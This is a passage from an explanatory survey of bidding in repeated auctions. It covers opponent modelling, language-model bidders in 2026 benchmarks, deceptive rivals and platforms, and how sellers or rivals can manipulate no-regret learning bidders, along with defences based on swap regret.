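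Most of the jump from 45% to 72% probably comes from charging more than cost rather than from modelling the rival. A company that always bids its own cost roughly breaks even, so it can win a match only if its rival does worse. The fixed bid also leaves room for profit, because a job usually costs less once a van is already going that way. It won 69% of its matches without any information about the rival. In an average tournament of 112 matches, the opponent model won 80.6 and the fixed bid 77.2, while each program's total varied by about three to five matches from one tournament to the next. Modelling the rival therefore added little here, at least in this crude form.

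All the simple programs were far from playing well, judging by the best student program's 97%. With 50 jobs to combine into routes, a company can gain a lot by estimating its own costs better, whatever it believes about its rival.

### Simulated bidders that learn

In the simulation by Mahfouz and colleagues, the program that modelled its rivals won 58.2% of auctions, against 34.5% for the learner without a model. Both valued the item equally, but the learner without a model may have earned more by paying less when it won. For example, over 50 auctions, a bidder who values the item at 1 would earn 5.8 by winning 29 times at a price of 0.8, but 6.8 by winning 17 times at 0.6. None of the bidders in the simulation played the equilibrium.

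Mahfouz and colleagues also tried a simulated stock exchange, where traders see orders but not who placed them. Given a single order and the state of the market, a neural network correctly identified which of four types of trader had placed it 88% of the time. Each type trades by known rules, so this might be a way to model rivals in markets that hide their identities, but Mahfouz and colleagues did not test whether it earns money.

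Hu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Opponent Modeling for Automatic Bidding in Online Repeated Auctions*, report profits, but the opponent their program models is mainly the seller. The seller uses past bids to estimate what bidders will pay and keeps adjusting its rules to raise revenue. Under those rules, bidding one's true value is best in any single round, but the seller learns from those bids to charge more. With two bidders and uniform values, truthful bidders each earn 1/12 per round. In the equilibrium of the long-run game, they each earn 1/6 by bidding (v + 1)/4, where v is the bidder's value.

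Each time it changes its bidding rule, the program first simulates how the seller would react and picks the change that earns the most after that reaction. It assumes that rival bidders hardly change, because Hu and colleagues found that predicting rivals without knowing their values led to large errors. The table compares the program with a learner that pursues only immediate profit.

| Rival | Profit of the immediate-profit learner | Profit of the program that models the seller |
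|---|---|---|
| Bids its true value | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Plays the equilibrium | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Two rivals who bid their true values | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Learns by predicting other players' learning | 0.12 | 0.31 |

This is one of the few experiments that include an equilibrium bidder, though only as a rival. Against it, the program earned no more than 0.167, which is what an equilibrium bidder earns against another. Against a truthful rival, the equilibrium rule would also earn 0.167 once the seller had finished learning, so the program's 0.20 is about 20% more. The gain from modelling is therefore real, but much smaller than it appears in the comparison with the immediate-profit learner.

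*A3M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an opponent model by removing it from a program that bids for several identical items at once. Without the model, the program responds to the average of all past rival bids. With it, the program keeps updating its estimate of rivals' current behaviour. Over 5,000 rounds against rivals whose behaviour did not change, the model cut regret by 27%, from 3,280 to 2,410. Against a rival that switched strategy every 1,000 rounds, it cut regret by 48%, from 5,830 to 3,020. It makes sense that tracking current behaviour helps more against a rival that changes, as the British electricity data also suggested. But the paper is a weak source, since it gives two different profits for the same version of the program under what seem to be the same conditions.

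### Language models in the 2026 benchmarks

Müller and Müller (2026), in *Cattle Trade*, tested seven of the cheaper language models in a four-player card game of auctions and bluffing, in which players bid for animal cards and try to complete sets of four. Müller and Müller also wrote three simple programs that do not learn. One of them, TrackerAgent, remembers every card and payment, estimates how much money each rival has left, and bids just above that. It won 54% of its games, where an average player would win 25%, and ranked above six of the seven language models. The models received the same information, but none kept track of it as well.

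The other two programs make it harder to credit TrackerAgent's rank to its opponent model. SetRaceAgent, which concentrates on completing its own sets, ranked only slightly below TrackerAgent. EconomyAgent also tracks rivals' money but spends cautiously, and it ranked well below both. Tracking rivals helped a program that used the information to buy.

When language models bid only against each other, their bids can move away from the equilibrium. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) describes repeated auctions in which neighbours sell electricity to one another. When every trader used a language model, the sellers gradually learned to exploit the buyers' poor alternatives and pushed prices above the equilibrium, taking a growing share of the gains from trade. Predictions based on these sellers' behaviour in early rounds would have underestimated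 their later prices.

The benchmark in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* gives the clearest picture of learning from incomplete records. A language model competes with three rule-based merchants for 24 customers over about 79 rounds, and after each sale everybody sees only the winning offer. A merchant who wins therefore never finds out how much more it could have charged. The results show the effect:

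| Model | Share of sales won | Profit per sale | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | $2.39 | $2,976 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | $1.83 | $2,614 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 76% | $1.38 | $1,936 |
| GPT-5.4, no extra reasoning | 36% | $0.40 | $266 |

Gemini won more often than Claude but earned less. More reasoning reduced the earnings GPT-5.4 missed through lost sales from $7,703 to $1,570, but increased those it missed by charging too little from $3,054 to $5,058. Even Claude earned only 32% of what a merchant with perfect hindsight would have earned against the same offers. A simple statistical learner that tracks how often each kind of offer wins earned $1,426, which is more than six of the eleven models earned at their basic settings. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

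Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers changed what they wanted without warning. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved fastest until then, raising their share of sales by 46 and 40 percentage points. But among the customers who had changed, they finished about 19 points below their earlier peak, while Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 3 points above its peak. The models' notes show that they noticed the losses within a few rounds. Those that failed to recover had settled on one new explanation and kept making small adjustments to it.

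## When opponents learn, change or mislead

Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 has learned to bid just above 0.50 against the round-number rival, who bids 0.25 or 0.50 equally often. The rival then raises its higher bid to 0.60.

| Bid | Expected profit before the change | Expected profit after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (equilibrium) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Just above 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Just above 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
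| Just above 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The best response to the old record is now the worst of the four bids. The bid just above 0.25 earns the same as before, because its profit never came from beating the rival's higher bid.

A bidder that estimates from its whole record reacts slowly. It returns to the bid just above 0.25 only once more than a sixth of that record comes from after the change, which takes about 20 rounds if it had watched for 100 and 200 if it had watched for 1,000. In each of those rounds it earns 0.05 less than the equilibrium bid would, but it earned 0.10 more in each earlier round, so it is still well ahead. A bidder that used only the latest 20 rounds would react after about four, but it would misjudge the unchanged rival 41% of the time, which would lower its earnings by an average of 0.010 per round.

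Watching one's own results is faster than either. Under the model, a bid just above 0.50 never loses, so the first loss proves the model wrong, and the rival's new bid causes a loss in every second round. A fall in the rival's bids is harder to notice. If the rival's higher bid drops to 0.40 and the seller publishes only the winning bid, the bidder keeps winning at just above 0.50 and never learns that it could earn 0.40 instead of 0.30.

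The rival may have changed its bidding for outside reasons, such as a rise in its costs, or in response to the bidder's own bids. It may also have bid as it did to mislead. The bidder needs to respond differently in each case.

### Rivals who drift

Many learning methods assume that the highest rival bid always comes from the same distribution. *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* defends this assumption for markets with many bidders, whose strategies are steady on average and do not depend on any one bidder's value. A contractor with only two rivals cannot rely on this argument.

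In *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2025) let rival bids change over time. They compare a bidder with someone who knows every rival bid in advance, a much harder standard than the best fixed rule. Over T rounds, the unavoidable shortfall grows roughly as √(TV), where V is the total distance the highest rival bid moves from one round to the next. If that bid rises steadily from 0.30 to 0.50 over 10,000 rounds, V is 0.2 and the shortfall is about 45, or less than 0.005 per round. If V grows in proportion to T, every method falls short by a fixed amount per round.

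The guarantee is useful against rivals whose bids change gradually. But the round-number rival jumps between 0.25 and 0.50 in about half of all rounds, even when its habits never change. V is therefore about 1,250 over 10,000 rounds, and the formula gives a shortfall of 0.35 per round, which is more than the 0.30 that a bidder with a perfect model of this rival earns.

The method of Hu and colleagues divides the rounds into blocks, restarts learning in each, and assumes that the next round will resemble the last. In simulations against rivals who spread a limited budget over many auctions, it earned more than multiplicative weights, especially when the rivals' budgets were tight. They also point out that bidding slightly too low loses the whole profit, while bidding slightly too high wastes only a little money. A bidder who expects rivals' bids to rise slightly can therefore bid 0.53 instead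 of 0.51, paying an extra 0.02 per round as a safety margin.

Small changes in a rival's habits do less harm in card games than in auctions. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) shows that if the probability of each of the opponent's moves is close to the model's estimate, the payoff is close to what the model predicts. This is little help in an auction, because a rival that raises its higher bid from 0.50 to 0.51 has hardly changed its behaviour but has cut the probability of a 0.50 bid from one half to zero. A bid of 0.505 then wins half as often.

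A rival can also change in a regular pattern. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation. This opponent plays each move equally often, as in equilibrium, but anyone who notices the order can win every round. Likewise, a rival who alternated between bids of 0.25 and 0.50 would have the same bid counts as the original rival. A bidder who relied on counts would earn 0.30 per round, while one who saw the pattern would earn 0.55 and 0.30 in turn, or 0.425 on average. Like Li and Huang's program, the paper's method departs from equilibrium only after a test shows that the opponent has.

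### Rivals who respond

Exploiting a rival can lead it to change its bids. Suppose the bidder's value is 0.8 in every round and bids are in whole cents. The rival finds that its bid of 0.50 always loses to 0.51, so it tries 0.52. The bidder answers with 0.53, and the rival with 0.54. Bidding 0.55 to beat that would leave the bidder a profit of 0.25, whereas a bid of 0.26 wins half the time and earns 0.27 on average, so the bidder drops to 0.26. The rival now needs only 0.27 to win, and bids start rising again. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports that the bids of persistent advertisers in frequent online auctions move in cycles and are not in equilibrium for a single auction.

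The bidder can exploit the rival while provoking it less by bidding just above 0.25. That bid loses every time the rival bids 0.50, so the rival has no reason to raise its higher bid. This costs the bidder only 0.025 per round as long as the rival's habits last. If the rival learns anything, it is that it could win with lower bids, which would benefit the bidder.

### Planted models

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) compares a player who deliberately misleads an opponent to a pool shark, who plays badly until the opponent agrees to play for money. The deceived players in its model are "count-based" learners, who respond to how often the opponent has made each move. A bidder who estimates a rival's bids from their past frequencies is this type of learner.

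Here is how a planted model works in an auction. The bidder always values the item at 0.8, the rival always values it at 0.9, and both know this. In the ordinary equilibrium the rival wins at about 0.80, so it earns 0.10 and the bidder earns nothing. Suppose the bidder best-responds to the record instead, and the rival knows it:

1. The rival bids 0.10 for 300 rounds. The bidder wins them all at just above 0.10.
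2. The rival switches to 0.50 and starts to win, earning 0.40 each time.
3. The bidder, counting every round equally, still thinks that its low bid usually wins. A bid just above 0.50 looks better only when the low bids make up less than 3/7 of the record, which takes another 400 rounds.

The rival earns 160 over the 700 rounds, or 0.229 per round, more than twice its equilibrium profit.

The rival could have earned the same 0.229 without deceit by announcing that it would bid 0.10 with probability 3/7 and 0.50 with probability 4/7. The bidder would then earn 0.30 from a bid just above either amount, so it might as well make the lower one. This is why *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* counts as deception only what a player earns beyond its Stackelberg utility, the most it can earn by committing to a strategy first while the other player best-responds. In this example the Stackelberg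 utility is about 0.36, which the rival earns by bidding zero about a third of the time and spreading its other bids up to 0.54 so that the bidder never gains by raising its own bid.

The bidder also gains from this, and both gains come at the seller's expense. The bidder earns 0.30 per round in the 700-round version, compared with nothing at the equilibrium.

A rival can use misleading bids to give a bidder a false model of its behaviour only if the bidder sees those bids. The bids of 0.10 all lose, so the seller must publish losing bids for this to work. *Information disclosure by a seller in sequential first price auctions* compares five disclosure policies, two of which meet this condition. When bidders' values persist across auctions, they may also disguise those values. *Signal-Jamming in a Sequential Auction* analyses an equilibrium in which they may do so until the last auction.

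A rival who bids high to mislead others might win and have to pay that bid. The seller or auction platform can report false bids without that risk. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (Foscari, Tullii and Perchet, 2026) studies a platform that awards the item honestly but tells the loser the higher of the real winning bid and an invented one. Suppose the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.50, and the invented bid anywhere from 0 to 1. A bidder with value 0.8 who learned from many such reports would bid 0.50 instead of the optimal 0.40. Its average profit would fall from 0.32 to 0.30, and the average price would rise from 0.41 to 0.50.

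The bidder can learn from its wins and losses alone, because the platform cannot fake them. In the worst case, the bidder's total regret then grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T, even if the bidder knows how the platform invents bids. When the invented bids are often low, the bidder can correct the reports and learn faster.

### Mean-based learners

Economists and computer scientists have studied how much someone can gain by manipulating a bidder who learns. Most results concern mean-based learners, a class that Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) defined in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*. Such a bidder adds up what each bid would have earned in all rounds so far, given its current value, and almost never picks a bid whose total is far behind the best. More exactly, if a bid trails by more than γT, where T is the number of rounds, the bidder picks it with probability at most γ, which shrinks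 towards zero as T grows.

Multiplicative weights is mean-based. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024) say in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* that best-responding to the average of the past record and nearly all the algorithms researchers had proposed for repeated first-price auctions are also mean-based.

Braverman and colleagues show how a seller can exploit such a buyer even with no other bidders. In their example, the buyer values the item at 1/4 with probability 1/2, at 1/2 with probability 1/4, and at 1 with probability 1/4. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. The seller instead lets the buyer bid only 0 or 1. A bid of 1 gets the item for free in the first 600 rounds and at a price of 1 after that.

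| Buyer's value | Total credited to bidding 1 after 600 rounds | Change per round after that | When the buyer stops bidding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0 | Never |
| 1/2 | 300 | −1/2 | Round 1,200 |
| 1/4 | 150 | −3/4 | Round 800 |

From round 601 to 800 the buyer pays 1 every time, and after that it pays 1 half the time, so the seller collects 400. With more possible bids, and free and expensive periods timed to match, the seller can collect almost 600, which is everything the item is worth to the buyer. The buyer still has no regret in the usual sense. For example, a buyer with value 1/2 ends with a net gain of zero, the same as if it had never bid.

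*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to several such buyers. The extension depends on an unusual auction in which a buyer has to consider bidding more than its value. If buyers never overbid, the seller gains less, but it can still run a first-price auction whose minimum price falls over time. In the example, the seller sets a minimum of 1/2 for 400 rounds and then 1/4. The buyer with value 1 keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because that bid built up a higher total payoff while 1/4 was below the minimum, and the seller collects 350.

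This matters in practice because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, advertising exchange operators often know the bidding algorithms in detail and may have designed them.

### What a rival bidder can take

A rival bidder has less power than a seller because it cannot change the rules. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, study a rival who knows that the other bidder is a mean-based no-regret learner. When the learner's value is fixed and known, the rival cannot average more than its Stackelberg utility. In the example with values 0.9 and 0.8, no sequence of bids would earn the rival much more than 0.36 per round over a long series of auctions.

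The proof starts from any sequence of rival bids. The rival can replace the losing ones with zeros without lowering its utility. The zeros make low bids look better in the learner's record, so the learner bids no more than before. Bidding zero is then close to the learner's best response to the overall distribution of the rival's bids. The rival would therefore have earned about as much by announcing that distribution as a mixed strategy, and by definition no mixed strategy earns more than the Stackelberg utility.

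The argument fails when the learner's value is private and changes from round to round. In Rubinstein and Zhao's construction, the rival's value is 1 and the learner's possible values double from 2 upwards. With four values, the learner draws 2, 4, 8 or 16 with probabilities 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The rival can win only when the learner bids very little, and a learner with a high value will pay to avoid losing. Under its best mixture, the rival would bid above zero in only 6% of rounds if the learner's value were always 16, compared with 39% if it were always 2.

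An announced mixture has to use one level. The 6% mixture beats every learner but earns only 0.031 per round. The 39% mixture works only when the value is 2, and earns 0.027. The best compromise, which does not work when the value is 16, earns about 0.052.

A rival who changes its bids over time can bid nothing for the first half of the series, which makes bidding nothing look excellent to the learner, and then become steadily more aggressive.

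| Stage | Share of all rounds | Values at which the learner still bids nothing | Chance of such a value | Rival's profit, averaged over the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival bids nothing | 50% | All | 100% | 0 |
| First | 3.3% | All | 100% | 0.016 |
| Second | 3.8% | 2, 4 and 8 | 87.5% | 0.016 |
| Third | 9.5% | 2 and 4 | 37.5% | 0.015 |
| Fourth | 33.3% | 2 | 12.5% | 0.015 |

At each stage the learner starts to fight back at one more value, but by then the rival has already profited from that value. Overall, the rival earns 0.062 per round, 18% more than from the best announced mixture. With ten values it earns about two and a half times as much as from that mixture, and the gap keeps growing as Rubinstein and Zhao add values.

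The auction was chosen to make the gap large, with a learner who values every item far more than its rival does, so the theorem does not show how much a rival could gain in a typical auction. The rival also has to know the learner's algorithm, the distribution of the learner's values and the length of the series. In games generally, finding the best manipulation can be computationally hard.

### Learners who cannot be steered

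Swap regret is a stricter measure than ordinary regret. It groups the rounds by the learner's move and measures how much more the learner could have earned in each group by switching to another move. If swap regret is small, the learner's move in each group was close to a best response to the rival's play in those rounds. The rival therefore earned at most about its Stackelberg utility in each group, and so overall.

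Private values need a further step. In the table above, a learner with value 2 bids nothing throughout, and its free wins in the first half hide its losses in the fourth stage. Polytope swap regret detects these losses by treating a complete rule, with a bid for every value, as one move. In the first stage the learner's rule is to bid nothing at any value, but by the fourth stage it is to bid nothing at value 2 and more at higher values. The fourth stage therefore forms its own group, in which the learner with value 2 would have done better to bid 1 and win every time. When the learner randomises, several mixtures of rules describe the same behaviour, and the definition uses the one with the lowest regret.

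*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that an opponent can earn at most about its Stackelberg utility against a learner with low polytope swap regret, in auctions and in other games with private information. This limit cannot be lower, because an opponent can always earn its Stackelberg utility from a no-regret learner by playing the right mixed strategy throughout. Rubinstein and Zhao prove a converse, that if a learner has high polytope swap regret in some game where no value is vanishingly rare, there is a game in which an opponent can exploit it.

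Rubinstein and Zhao's improved algorithm provides this protection in first-price auctions with N possible bids, but its computing time grows exponentially with N, and its regret bound is of the order of √(4^N × N × T) over T rounds. With only ten possible bids, the bound falls to 0.01 per round after about 100 billion rounds, ignoring constants. Zhao reports that in 2025 Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found an efficient algorithm, based on a related measure called profile swap regret, that also protects against opponents in general.

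### Protection against the seller only

Buyers have a simpler defence against sellers. Braverman and colleagues noticed that the buyer in their example would have done better at value 1/2 by copying its own behaviour at value 1/4 and stopping at round 800. They built an algorithm that has no regret for not copying its own play at other values. A seller facing this algorithm earns no more than Myerson's optimum, the most that a single auction can raise from buyers who respond optimally. With one buyer, this is the revenue from the best fixed price.

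Kumar and colleagues found a simpler method with lower regret. The bidder describes its whole rule by the share of rounds in which it would make each bid, with the highest bids going to the highest values, and keeps no separate totals for each value. With bids of 0, 1/2 and 1, the shares might be 50%, 30% and 20%. After each round, the bidder calculates how slightly different shares would have changed its average profit, and adjusts the shares in the direction that would have earned more.

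Why this works is easiest to see with one buyer and one price. Suppose the buyer buys in a share q of rounds, and the lowest value at which it buys is w. If the seller charges r, the seller earns qr per round on average. A fixed price of w would have raised qw, which cannot exceed Myerson's optimum. The seller's excess over that optimum is therefore at most q(r − w), which is exactly how much higher buying nothing scores in the algorithm. A no-regret algorithm prevents such a difference from accumulating, so the seller's excess stays small.

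Two 2026 papers independently showed that the shares matter more than the particular algorithm. Zhao proves that any no-regret algorithm, including multiplicative weights, protects the bidders if they all use it on the shares in this way. This holds even if the seller changes the auction format every round, provided that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, prove a similar result for one buyer and extend it to a buyer who has to learn the distribution of its own values. For 10,000 rounds and 100 possible bids, their bound on the seller's total excess is around 215, against 1,000 for the method of Kumar and colleagues, ignoring constants. They also construct a case in which the buyer has zero regret in the ordinary sense but the seller still takes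 more than Myerson's optimum per round on average.

These results cover sellers, not rival bidders, and Zhao states that his paper does not address manipulation in general. A limit on the seller's revenue does not stop a rival from profiting by keeping the learner's bids low, because low bids also reduce that revenue. In the example with four values, the rival gains exactly when the learner bids nothing. A bidder who fears its competitors more than the platform still needs low polytope or profile swap regret, or a rule that ignores the record.
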